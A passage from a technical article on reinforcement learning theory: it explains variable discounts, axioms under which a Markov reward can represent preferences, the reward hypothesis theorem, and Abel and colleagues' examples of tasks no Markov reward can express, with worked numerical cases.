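To see this, we can solve for R and Γ one action at a time. For staying on the high path, the utilities of never jumping and of jumping after one step give two equations:

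- 50 = R + 50Γ
- 60 = R + 70Γ

Subtracting the first from the second gives 10 = 20Γ, so Γ = 0.5 and R = 25. For staying on the middle path, the equations are 0 = R + 0 × Γ and 70 = R + 80Γ, so R = 0 and Γ = 0.875. Each of the other three actions appears in only one equation, which isn't enough to determine its discount. Pitis chooses 0.9 for all three.

| Action | R | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |
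| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

These values reproduce every utility in the example and satisfy horizon continuity. If an agent on the high path delays its jump by 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps, its utility is 70, 60, 55 or 52.5, which approaches the 50 it gets for never jumping. On the middle path, the corresponding utilities are 80, 70, 61.25 and about 53.6, approaching 0.

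A designer could keep γ = 0.9 by making the reward depend on how long the agent has been walking. An agent that has spent n steps on the high path would get 25 × (0.5/0.9)ⁿ for the next one, and the discounted total would be the correct 50. But the reward would no longer be Markov unless the state included n.

### Rewards depend on the origin of utility, discounts do not

Utility has no natural zero, so we can add a constant k to every utility without changing any preference. The equation then becomes

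U + k = [R + k(1 − Γ)] + Γ E[U′ + k]

where U′ is the utility from the next state. Each reward changes by k(1 − Γ), but Γ stays the same. Epstein proved the corresponding result for consumption streams.

Adding a constant to every utility changes all rewards by the same amount if the discount is fixed, so their order stays the same. The order can change if the discount varies. On the cliff, staying high has a reward of 25 and staying low has a reward of 10, but subtracting 100 from every utility changes these rewards to −25 and 0. It therefore makes no sense to ask which step is more rewarding in itself.

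The discount does say something about the preference. It is the ratio between two differences in utility:

Γ(s,a) = [U(s, aΠ) − U(s, aΩ)] / [E U(s′, Π) − E U(s′, Ω)]

The discount measures how much the choice between two later plans matters before the action, compared with how much it matters afterwards. If the discount for staying high is 0.5, one step of delay halves the difference in value between the two plans.

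### Can the discount be greater than 1?

The theorem requires the discount Γ to be positive but sets no upper limit on its value for a single action. R. F. Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) derived the same kind of equation but concluded that the discount cannot exceed 1.

They argue that each repetition of an action multiplies the difference in utility between two futures by Γ. If Γ = 1.2, a difference of 1 grows to 6.2 after ten repetitions and to about 9,100 after fifty. With enough repetitions the difference exceeds any limit, so utility cannot be bounded.

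In Epstein's main theorem, bounded utility follows from continuity, because consumption always stays within a fixed range and streams count as close if they differ only in the distant future. When Epstein switches to Koopmans's notion of closeness, he has to assume that utility is bounded.

Pitis replies that the argument requires preferences over sequences that may be impossible, like the chess game that repeats one opening move. If an action can happen just once, a discount of 1.2 increases differences between futures by only 20%.

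He also gives an example where the agent can repeat the action but not reliably. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path has a 50% chance of slipping to the middle path at each step, and that the discount for trying is 1.2 instead of 0.5. If it slips, it jumps to the low path at the next step. The utility X of trying to stay high for as long as possible satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80)

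so X = 182.5. The discounted rewards for staying high forever would add up to infinity, but the probability of that is zero. At each step, the chance of still being on the high path halves while the weight on the future grows by 20%, so on average the weight shrinks by a factor of 0.6.

This second example is easier to dispute. There is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent first slips on its tenth attempt, and this outcome is worth about 1,144. Longer runs are worth more, without limit. Someone who wants every possible trajectory to have a utility below some fixed bound must reject the example, but they can still accept a discount above 1 for an action that the agent can take only once.

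Horizon continuity does require discounting in the long run if there are finitely many states and the utilities of the available policies vary enough from state to state. Under these conditions, Pitis proves that the powers of a matrix M shrink to zero, where M's entry for s and s′ is Γ(s,π(s)) times the probability of moving from s to s′ under policy π. The reason is that switching from π to Ω after n steps, instead of following π forever, changes the utility by Mⁿ times the difference between the utilities of Ω and π, and horizon continuity makes this change approach zero as n grows.

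Economists already use discount factors above 1. A discount factor based on an interest rate r is 1/(1 + r), which exceeds 1 when r is negative. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) reports that rates were negative about a third of the time in long historical records. A planner may therefore need discount factors above 1, although these rates are market prices and do not determine what a rational agent should prefer.

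### The optimising MDP

If only the best policy matters, a fixed discount is enough. As the first section explained, any fixed γ below 1 gives an MDP with the right optimal policy and optimal values if the reward is R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γE[U\*(s′)], where U\* is the utility of acting optimally. For each γ, this is the only reward function that works. Pitis calls the result the *optimising MDP*.

The rewards we calculated for the cliff with γ = 0.9 are exactly the ones this formula gives. The MDP that put the two "never jump" policies in the wrong order is therefore the optimising MDP. It correctly tells the agent to jump at once, but it misjudges what happens if the agent never does:

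| | True utility | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay high forever | 50 | 60 | 50 | −30 | −930 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 | 70 | 60 | −20 | −920 |

The optimising MDP gives the correct loss for a single mistake but the wrong total for repeated mistakes. On either path, staying one step too long lowers utility by 10. If the agent makes this mistake forever, the total loss is 10/(1 − Γ), which is 20 on the high path and 80 on the middle path. Jumping at once has utility 70 on the high path and 80 on the middle path, so the correct utilities of staying forever are 70 − 20 = 50 and 80 − 80 = 0. The MDP, with γ = 0.9, instead gives a total loss of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 on both paths.

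This can mislead an agent that is still learning. Suppose it starts on the high path and has learned to make the first jump but not the second. If it jumps to the middle path and gets stuck there, its score under the MDP rises from −30, the score for staying high, to −20. But its true utility, with the values of R and Γ in the table above, falls from 50 to −2.

The same problem affects *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The optimising MDP guarantees that some reward function explains any optimal behaviour that satisfies the axioms. But a reward function that perfectly explains an expert's behaviour may still rank a beginner's mistakes in the wrong order. Pitis therefore suggests inferring both R and Γ. He also mentions letting the agent choose among goals first and then using a separate MDP to pursue the chosen goal.

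### White's variable discounts

Variable discounts were already in use for practical reasons. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) defines a task by a reward function and a discount γ(s,a,s′) between 0 and 1, and keeps both separate from the environment. A task can also specify which policies to consider and how much each starting state matters.

One benefit is that the same framework covers tasks that end and tasks that don't. Usually, a task ends in an artificial final state where nothing more happens. White instead sends the agent back to the start with a discount of 0 on that transition, so later rewards don't count towards the attempt that just finished.

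Discounts between 0 and 1 can also link parts of a task. In White's example, a taxi has to pick up and deliver a passenger, with a penalty for every step and extra penalties for turns, which double when the passenger is on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi ignores what comes afterwards, arrives facing an inconvenient direction, and gets a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it plans ahead and gets −7.7.

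An agent can fail at its task if the discount depends on the wrong thing. When White applied a discount of 0 whenever the taxi was at the pickup platform with a passenger, the taxi never delivered anyone. It kept leaving the platform and coming back, because each return cut off all future penalties.

Pitis says his result justifies a slight generalisation of White's approach, since it allows discounts above 1. But White's discount can also depend on where the action leads, which Pitis's axioms do not always allow. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and the discount is 0 on entering A and 1 on entering B. Plan X is worth 10 in A and 0 in B, while plan Y is worth 0 in A and 4 in B. Before the action, Y is better because A does not count. After the action, but before the agent knows which room it is in, X is better on average. This violates dynamic consistency,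 though the agent can avoid any harm by following X in A and Y in B.

### Planning and learning with variable discounts

White proves that repeated updates still converge to a policy's value if, roughly, the policy keeps reaching some transition with a discount below 1. Pitis left a full analysis of discounts above 1 to later work.

The economists Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, prove that an optimal policy exists and that the standard planning algorithms converge even if the discount sometimes exceeds 1. They assume only that, for some number of steps n, the expected product of the next n discounts is below 1 from every starting state. For example, the condition holds if the discount is 0.9 or 1.05 with equal probability, independently in each period, because its average is 0.975. However, their discount depends only on circumstances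 the agent cannot influence.

*Dynamic Programming* extends these results to finite problems where the discount depends on the state, the action and the next state. The results hold if, for every policy, the powers of the matrix of discounted transition probabilities shrink to zero. Pitis derived this property from horizon continuity. So in a finite problem where his result applies, an agent that satisfies the axioms has an optimal policy and can find it with standard methods.

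The error in our estimates may grow before it shrinks. In the example where the agent slips, suppose we evaluate its policy by repeated updates, starting with estimates that are too high by 1 in every state. After two updates, the error for the high path has grown to 1.26. It falls below 1 only after the seventh update, and then continues towards zero.

Planning algorithms assume that the transition probabilities are known. An agent that has to learn from experience can face further problems. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) shows that ordinary Q-learning with state-dependent discounts can converge to the wrong values and therefore the wrong policy. A discount of 1 is one possible source of such errors. Suppose that waiting has a discount of 1, brings no reward and leaves the agent in the same state. Q-learning then updates the estimated value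 of waiting toward the highest estimate for any action in that state. If a run of lucky outcomes inflates the estimate for another action, the estimate for waiting can rise with it and stay too high even after further experience has corrected the other one. Waiting forever also violates the condition of long-run discounting.

Some researchers let the agent learn the discount. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to choose a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. They compare each one-step estimate with rewards collected over several steps, rather than just minimising the error in the agent's value estimates, because the network can reduce that error by making the estimates depend less on the future. In one test, minimising the error produced nearly the same discount everywhere. On a simulated humanoid robot, their method raised the average return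 of one standard algorithm from about 5,371 to about 6,908. It also beat a standard version of that algorithm in a four-week trial on a logistics platform.

These results do not show that anyone's preferences have variable discounts. Wang and colleagues use the discount to reduce estimation errors, not to express what the agent should want. Their convergence proofs also assume that the discount function is fixed and stays below 1.

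A designer who wants Γ to express a preference has to find the right values for Γ, and small errors can have large effects. Raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady reward by 11%. The right discount also depends on the length of a step, so a discount of 0.81 per step becomes 0.9 if each step is split into two. Pitis suggests it may be easier to ask how much one state contributes to the long-run weight of another. This quantity combines the discounts and transition probabilities over the whole future and does not depend on the length of a step.

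## Exactly when does a scalar reward represent a preference?

Pitis derived a reward and a variable discount from axioms about prospects. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, as well as Bowling and colleagues, instead rank lotteries over trajectories and give necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to represent the ranking. These conditions limit how much the past may matter. Without such a limit, the reward hypothesis is easy to prove but has almost no content.

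### Rewards that always exist

Suppose a goal is just a deterministic stationary policy that the designer wants the agent to follow. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the designer can give a reward of 1 for every action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other action. This makes the policy optimal. But the designer must already know the policy, and might reject the resulting ranking of imperfect policies.

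There is also a reward that gets the whole ranking right. If preferences over lotteries of trajectories satisfy the vNM axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition t after h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory, because the intermediate utilities cancel. For trajectories of a fixed length, Colaço Carr and colleagues state that a preference satisfies the vNM axioms if and only if the expected sum of some history-dependent reward represents it.

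To see what such a reward looks like, suppose a delivery robot travels from a depot to a bridge by a quiet path or a busy road. It then leaves a parcel on the customer's porch or at the kerb. Reaching the bridge is worth 3 by the path and 2 by the road. The customer prefers the porch, but the road leaves mud on the wheels, and a muddy porch is worse than a parcel at the kerb. The four complete trips have these utilities:

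- Path, then porch: 13
- Path, then kerb: 11
- Road, then porch: 8
- Road, then kerb: 10

The reward for going from the bridge to the porch is 13 − 3 = 10 after the path, but 8 − 2 = 6 after the road. The reward for going to the kerb is 8 in both cases.

Here the reward depends on a single fact about the past, but in general it can depend on the entire history. With ten possible transitions at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, and the reward for the next step can differ after each of them. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute such a reward, since that can require remembering the whole history.

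Allowing this kind of reward also makes the hypothesis trivial, because every preference that satisfies the vNM axioms has one, and it is only the utility function written as a list of differences. The hypothesis becomes informative when we require the reward to be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest transition.

### Three conditions on the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh extend the vNM axioms with one of three conditions, each stronger than the last. They illustrate all three with a process that, like the robot's trip, has two routes to a midpoint and two possible endings.

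The weakest condition is *memorylessness*. If two lotteries start from the same state, putting the same trajectory in front of both must leave their order unchanged. The customer who worries about mud violates this. From the bridge, the customer prefers the porch to the kerb (10 against 8), but putting the busy road in front of both reverses the order.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that a preference satisfies the vNM axioms and memorylessness if and only if every transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

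u(t, τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

represents it. Here τ is whatever follows t, and the empty trajectory has utility 0. The proof works like the one for Pitis's variable discount, with memorylessness in place of dynamic consistency. Two numbers per transition now replace one number per trajectory.

Unlike Pitis's theory, this one has a natural zero, because the empty trajectory counts as the same outcome in every state. Only the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. A positive reward therefore means that taking the step and then stopping is better than stopping before it.

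Now suppose the wheels stay clean but the quiet path is slow, so the delivery counts for half as much. If we treat each route as one transition for simplicity, the path has a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the road has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 1. Path and porch are worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, while road and kerb are worth 2 + 8 = 10. This customer prefers the path to the road if the trip ends at the bridge, and prefers the porch to the kerb, but would choose road and kerb over path and porch. Memorylessness allows this because it only concerns trajectories that share a past.

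The second condition, *additivity*, rules it out. For any trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, any lotteries L and M that start there, and any other lotteries N and K, it requires that

p(τ₁, L) + (1−p)N is at least as good as p(τ₁, M) + (1−p)K

if and only if the same is true with τ₂ in place of τ₁. N and K work like weights on a balance. By varying them, we can measure how strongly someone prefers L to M, and additivity requires the shared past to leave that strength unchanged.

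Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also give a simpler condition that can replace additivity if the preference is memoryless. In the example, it requires these two gambles to be equally good:

- a coin flip between path and porch, and road and kerb
- a coin flip between path and kerb, and road and porch

Both gambles give each route and each ending a probability of one half, and differ only in which route goes with which ending. The customer who finds the path slow values the first gamble at (8 + 10)/2 = 9 and the second at (7 + 12)/2 = 9.5, so this customer's preferences are not additive.

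One of the two pasts can also be empty, so adding a step must not change the strength of later preferences either. Every multiplier must therefore be 1, which makes utility a plain sum of rewards. Even a discount of 0.9 violates additivity, since each extra step weakens later preferences by 10%. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh accommodate a constant discount by changing the environment. For a discount of 0.9, adding an extra 10% chance that the process ends after each step makes the expected plain sum equal the expected discounted sum in the original process.

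Additivity also makes preferences easier to determine. Pitis needed comparisons between different starting states. If preferences are additive, however, the comparisons from one starting state determine those from every state the agent can reach. For example, if path and porch are worth 13 from the depot and the path alone is worth 3, then going from the bridge to the porch must be worth 10.

The strongest condition is *path-obliviousness*, under which only the start and end of a trajectory matter. Chess, tennis and freestyle swimming are like this, but in gymnastics and diving the judges score how the athlete performs. If the agent can reach every state from some starting state, utility then takes the form

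u(τ) = φ(last state) − φ(first state)

where φ, the *potential*, assigns a number to each state. Suppose the potentials are 0 for the depot, 3 for the bridge, 13 for the porch and 11 for the kerb. The route then makes no difference, and any loop that returns to its starting point is worth 0.

| Trip | vNM axioms only | Memoryless | Additive | Path-oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, porch | 13 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
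| Path, kerb | 11 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Road, porch | 8 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Road, kerb | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

### Turning the hypothesis into a theorem

Bowling and colleagues interpret the wording of the reward hypothesis through four assumptions:

- "Goals and purposes" are preferences over lotteries of finite histories, which consist of the agent's observations and actions.
- One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onward, its histories are always at least as good.
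- "Maximisation of the cumulative sum" means comparing policies in the same way by their expected running totals, R₁ + γ₁R₂ + γ₁γ₂R₃ + …, where each discount depends on the latest transition and lies between 0 and 1.
- A reward and discount express a goal if they rank all policies in the same order as the goal does.

Ranking policies by which one eventually gets ahead and stays ahead lets a single definition cover tasks that end, discounted tasks, and endless tasks without a discount. Bowling and colleagues prove that, without a discount, a policy with a higher average reward eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. If two policies have the same average, the one with the higher bias does.

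For discounted tasks, the rule can break ties between policies that the usual objective ranks as equal. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose policy A gets a reward of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while policy B gets nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step. Both have a return of exactly 1. But A's running total is 1 from the first step, while B's approaches 1 without reaching it, so the rule ranks A strictly higher. Abel and Ho call the rule one natural choice among others, and Bowling and colleagues mention as alternatives the conditions that Sobel and Pitis used.

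### Temporal γ-indifference

The assumptions so far do not guarantee a Markov reward, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to the four vNM axioms. It has to relate the strength of preferences before and after a step without using utilities, because it is an axiom about preferences.

Suppose A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. In utilities, u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Dividing by two shows that a coin flip between A and D is as good as a coin flip between B and C. We can check this just by asking whether someone prefers one coin flip to the other.

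If the first difference is α times the second, the same argument works with unequal probabilities. A mixture of A and D with probabilities 1/(1+α) and α/(1+α) is as good as a mixture of B and C with the same probabilities.

*Temporal γ-indifference* applies this to a single pair of lotteries, A and B, with and without a transition t in front. For every t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, if p = 1/(1+γ(t)), these two lotteries are equally good for all A and B:

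- (t, A) with probability p, and B otherwise
- (t, B) with probability p, and A otherwise

In other words, the difference between A and B after t is γ(t) times the difference between them without t.

The slow path has γ = 0.5, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The first lottery is a 2/3 chance of path and porch, worth 8, and a 1/3 chance of going from the bridge to the kerb, also worth 8. The second is a 2/3 chance of path and kerb, worth 7, and a 1/3 chance of going from the bridge to the porch, worth 10. Both lotteries are worth 8, as the axiom requires.

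If γ(t) = 1, the probabilities are equal, so the agent faces a coin flip between two histories. It is indifferent to which one t delays, even if one is much better than the other.

The theorem is that a preference satisfies the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

represents it. The proof is short:

1. The vNM axioms provide a utility function. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone.
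2. In the new axiom, let A be any history h and let B be the empty history. Taking utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).
3. Conversely, if this equation holds, u(t, h) − γ(t) u(h) equals r(t) for every h. It is therefore the same for A and B, which is what the axiom requires.

The proof is short because the axiom is nearly the conclusion, stated in terms of lotteries instead of utilities. The theorem is therefore a precise translation between the two, but the case for the hypothesis still depends on whether goals satisfy the axiom.

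### When a step erases a later preference

Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the vNM axioms, the new axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. They also state that it is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. The second equivalence holds if γ(t) is positive but fails when γ(t) = 0.

When γ(t) = 0, temporal γ-indifference makes (t, A) and (t, B) equally good for all A and B, so nothing that follows t matters. Memorylessness, however, requires (t, A) to be better than (t, B) whenever A is better than B. In football, scoring a goal is better than missing, but after the final whistle the two are equally good. This preference can satisfy temporal γ-indifference, with a discount of 0 for the whistle, but it violates memorylessness. Bowling and colleagues' proof covers only positive discounts. Their main theorem is unaffected, since memorylessness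 isn't part of its statement.

The exception matters because the theorem uses a discount of 0 to handle tasks that end. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) repairs the definition of memorylessness by adding a second case, so that each event must either preserve the ranking of all continuations or make them all equally good. Events of the second kind are called terminal, and the multiplier is 0 exactly for these events.

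An agent that keeps acting after such an event can be indifferent between two plans now but prefer one of them later. This can happen to White's agents when they return to the start with a discount of 0. Pitis's version of dynamic consistency rules this out by requiring every discount to be positive.

Memorylessness allows multipliers above 1, as Pitis does, but temporal γ-indifference excludes them by definition. The need to keep utility bounded cannot justify excluding them, because temporal γ-indifference still allows γ(t) = 1, and the total reward for repeating a step then grows without bound.

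Shakerinava and colleagues also state the axiom with the same γ for every event, which gives the standard discounted sum. Their version requires comparisons only between mixtures of individual sequences, and the independence axiom extends the result to all lotteries.

They then drop continuity, so utility becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, where a later number matters only if all the earlier ones are equal. The recursive equation still holds, but each event now has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount. Memorylessness therefore allows the reward not to depend on the past, but continuity is also needed to make it a single number.

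*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to agents that rank probability distributions of the return. The adapted axiom requires that multiplying every return by γ multiplies all differences in utility by the same factor α, which need not equal γ. For example, if returns are never negative and utility is the square root of the return, γ = 0.81 gives α = 0.9. A risk-averse agent can therefore satisfy this condition.

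### Building the reward from comparisons

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds r and γ for a preference known to satisfy the five axioms. For each transition t, it uses one history consisting of t alone and another consisting of t twice in a row.

1. Sort all these histories, along with the empty one, from worst to best.
2. For each history, search for the probability at which it is exactly as good as a gamble between the best and worst histories on the list.
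3. Use these probabilities of the best history as utilities, and subtract the empty history's value from all of them, so that its utility becomes 0.
4. Set r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(t, t)/u(t) − 1.

Solving u(t, t) = r(t) + γ(t) r(t) for γ(t) gives γ(t) = u(t, t)/r(t) − 1. For example, if the probabilities are 0.40 for the empty history, 0.60 for one delivery and 0.78 for two, subtracting 0.40 gives utilities of 0.20 for one delivery and 0.38 for two. Then r = 0.20 and γ = 0.38/0.20 − 1 = 0.9.

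The number of comparisons needed for sorting grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions. With 1,000 combinations of observation and action, sorting takes about 20,000 comparisons, and the search for the probabilities adds several more for each history. This is feasible for a small problem, but a robot with a camera has far too many possible observations.

The answers must also be precise. If someone values one delivery at 0.61 instead of 0.60, the calculated discount γ falls from 0.9 to about 0.81, and the agent's time horizon, 1/(1 − γ), shrinks from 10 steps to about 5.

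If r(t) = 0, the formula for γ fails because it divides 0 by 0. This is a common case, since almost every move in chess has a reward of 0. We can avoid the problem by putting some other history h after t, as long as h does not have utility 0, and using

γ(t) = [u(t, h) − u(t)] / u(h)

Some of the questions may also be hard to answer because they concern impossible histories, such as delivering the same parcel twice. Pitis objects to ranking such histories, and anyone who has to supply the comparisons faces this problem in practice.

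### Was the hypothesis settled?

Under the four assumptions, a Markov reward exists for a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the five axioms. The hypothesis is false if "all goals" includes every preference that satisfies the vNM axioms. For example, the customer who worries about mud satisfies the vNM axioms but violates temporal γ-indifference. The difference between porch and kerb is 10 − 8 = 2 from the bridge and 8 − 10 = −2 after the busy road, so the road would need a discount of −1.

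Wanting to keep a porch clean is not obviously irrational. The customer's preferences even satisfy *sequential consistency*, a condition that follows from independence but that Bowling and colleagues consider much harder to reject. It requires the customer to rank the options that follow a possible history the same way once that history is certain. The customer can plan to have the parcel left at the kerb if the robot takes the road, and will still want this when the robot arrives at the bridge muddy.

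So the theorem states a condition that goals must meet for a Markov reward to express them, but it doesn't show that every rational goal meets it. It is compatible with *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, which bases its argument on particular goals that no Markov reward can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for multi-objective goals, risk-sensitive goals, and modal goals, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. It finds that Markov rewards cannot express most goals in any of these classes.

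A defender of the hypothesis can answer many such examples by enlarging the state. If the robot's observations at the bridge include the mud on its wheels, a Markov reward can represent the customer's preference. Bowling and colleagues allow this when the goal belongs to a designer, whose observations can include the state of a small memory device. But if we may add anything to the state, we can add the whole history, and then a suitable reward always exists, so the useful question is how much memory a goal needs.

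Haskell answers that question for problems with a fixed end date. The result is a way to evaluate plans step by step, but the evaluation need not take the form of a reward plus a discounted future. To be usable for planning, this smaller memory must also determine both which actions are available and how good they are.

Whether a *scalar* reward is enough is debatable, even for memoryless goals. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that it may not be enough, because the agent also needs the multiplier as a second signal. Bowling and colleagues instead count a variable discount as part of what "cumulative sum" means. Their designer can combine the reward and multiplier by sending rewards with the discount already applied. But then the agent receives 10 for delivering to the porch after the road and 5 for the same step after the slow path. So for this customer, a single number per step cannot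 depend only on the latest transition.

Another objection is that people are not rational enough for the theory to apply to them. Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others found that human behaviour departs systematically from the vNM axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. Someone who wants to stop smoking may have a coherent goal and still light a cigarette.

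This reply works when people fail to act on coherent goals, but not when the goals conflict or are incomplete. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes people can express all their goals rationally. These cases are also hard to tell apart when an agent learns its goal from human choices, because an inconsistent choice could be a mistake or reflect what the person wants.

In "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" (2024), David Abel, who helped prove the theorem, and his colleagues argue that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms and should ask whether this is appropriate. Completeness, for example, requires a comparison between a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, even if the two have no common measure. They recommend being open to other ways of describing goals and note that preferences are only one way, which puts the theorem's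 first assumption in question as well as its axioms.

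## Which goals can no Markov reward express?

In 2021, two years before the theorem about the five axioms, Abel and colleagues looked for goals that no Markov reward can express, without starting from axioms. They described three forms that Alice's task might take and asked whether every task of each form has a reward function that conveys it to Bob.

They held Bob's environment fixed, with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor that Alice cannot change. Policies are deterministic and stationary. The three kinds of task are:

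- A set of acceptable policies. A reward function captures it if every acceptable policy has a higher value in the start state than every other policy. In the strict version, the acceptable policies must also tie.
- An order on policies. Alice might call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and leave the rest unranked.
- An order on trajectories of a fixed length. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

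Their theorem states that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture. A single small example proves it for all three.

### Different actions in two states

Suppose a robot alternates between two shops and stocks each one with either apples or pears. The owner wants the shops to sell different fruit but doesn't mind which shop sells which. Two of the four policies are acceptable.

The fruit the robot stocks doesn't affect where it goes next, so it visits the two shops equally often under every policy. With γ = 0.9, the visits to the first shop have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + ⋯ = 5.26, and those to the second have a total weight of 4.74. A policy's value is therefore 5.26 times the reward for its fruit in the first shop, plus 4.74 times the reward for its fruit in the second.

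If AP means apples in the first shop and pears in the second, it follows that

V(AP) + V(PA) = V(AA) + V(PP)

because each side includes each fruit once in each shop. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, so no reward function can do this. For instance, rewarding apples in the first shop and pears in the second with 1 each gives AP a value of 10, but PA gets 0, less than either unacceptable policy. The owner's preference violates temporal γ-indifference, since the better fruit for the second shop depends on what the robot did in the first.

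Now suppose the owner accepts every policy except pears in both shops. A reward of 1 for apples ranks the acceptable policies, with values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, above the unacceptable one, with a value of 0. But no reward function can give the three acceptable policies equal values, because the equation would then give the fourth the same value.

Abel and colleagues note that changing γ or the transition probabilities does not make the original task expressible. An argument from their proofs explains why. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every state. A series of such changes leads from any acceptable policy to an optimal one. The value in the start state never falls during the series, so every policy in it must be acceptable too. Any two acceptable policies must therefore be connected by a series of single-state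 changes that passes only through acceptable policies. The original task does not meet this condition, because AP and PA differ in both shops and both policies in between are unacceptable.

The same test explains another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which a robot should go all the way around a grid in either direction. If we reverse one action of the clockwise policy, the robot moves back and forth between two squares.

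Inexpressible sets exist in any environment where at least two states offer a choice, because we can pick two policies that differ in exactly two of those states. In an environment with one state, however, rewarding the acceptable actions captures any set, so Abel and Ho's 2026 restatement of the theorem for every finite environment is too strong.

### States the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues give a second example that is easier to dismiss. An agent starts in the left of two states and never reaches the right one. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right. The policy that takes action 2 in both states produces the same behaviour, so every reward function gives both policies the same value.

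Pitis's axioms rule out this preference because it concerns actions that the agent will never take. Bowling and colleagues call it a "steady-state type" failure and object that the agent would have to experience impossible outcomes to achieve its goal. They attribute the failure to defining goals as behaviour, which leaves little need for intelligence.

If someone cares about the right-hand state because the agent might end up there after all, for example because a person moves it, then the description of the environment should give that event some probability. A reward for the prescribed actions would then make Alice's policy the best one. The shops example doesn't have this weakness, because the robot visits both shops and takes every action the owner cares about.

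### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also provide a procedure that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies that must tie, it works as follows:

1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
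3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. A policy's value is the sum of its discounted visits times the rewards, so each requirement is a linear equation or inequality.
4. Use linear programming to find the rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead of the fringe by the largest margin. If the largest margin is zero, no reward function captures the task.

Checking the fringe is enough because any series of improvements from an unacceptable policy to the optimum must pass through the fringe. With 20 states and 4 actions, each acceptable policy has at most 60 neighbours, out of about a trillion policies in total.

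The procedure's running time is polynomial in the length of Alice's description of the task, but that description can be very long. A complete order on a trillion policies has a trillion entries. The procedure also requires that the transition probabilities are known and that rewards can be any number. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard if rewards can only be 0 or 1.

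One experiment ran the procedure on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting to estimate how many tasks are expressible. The standard environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and γ = 0.95, and the standard set contained two of the 81 possible policies. The experiment varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

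In nearly every setting, some sets of acceptable policies were inexpressible. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies could differ in value, and fewer when the sets were larger or their policies were less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not confined to contrived examples. But people do not choose their goals by drawing policies at random, so we can't infer from the experiment what fraction of human goals a Markov reward can express.

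A second experiment used the grid world with a goal and a fire, but the agent now slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious, moving in a safe direction when next to the fire and relying on a slip to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning for 250 episodes of 10 steps each, and repeated this 50 times. Agents trained with the procedure's reward quickly learned an acceptable policy. Those trained with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire fell slightly short of an acceptable policy, because that reward favours different behaviour. The procedure's reward had an advantage, since Alice had to know the acceptable policies to construct it.

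### Goals about what the agent could do

A reward function that works in one environment may fail in another. The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent only to keep the option of going back, so it is one of the modal goals that Skalse and Abate study.

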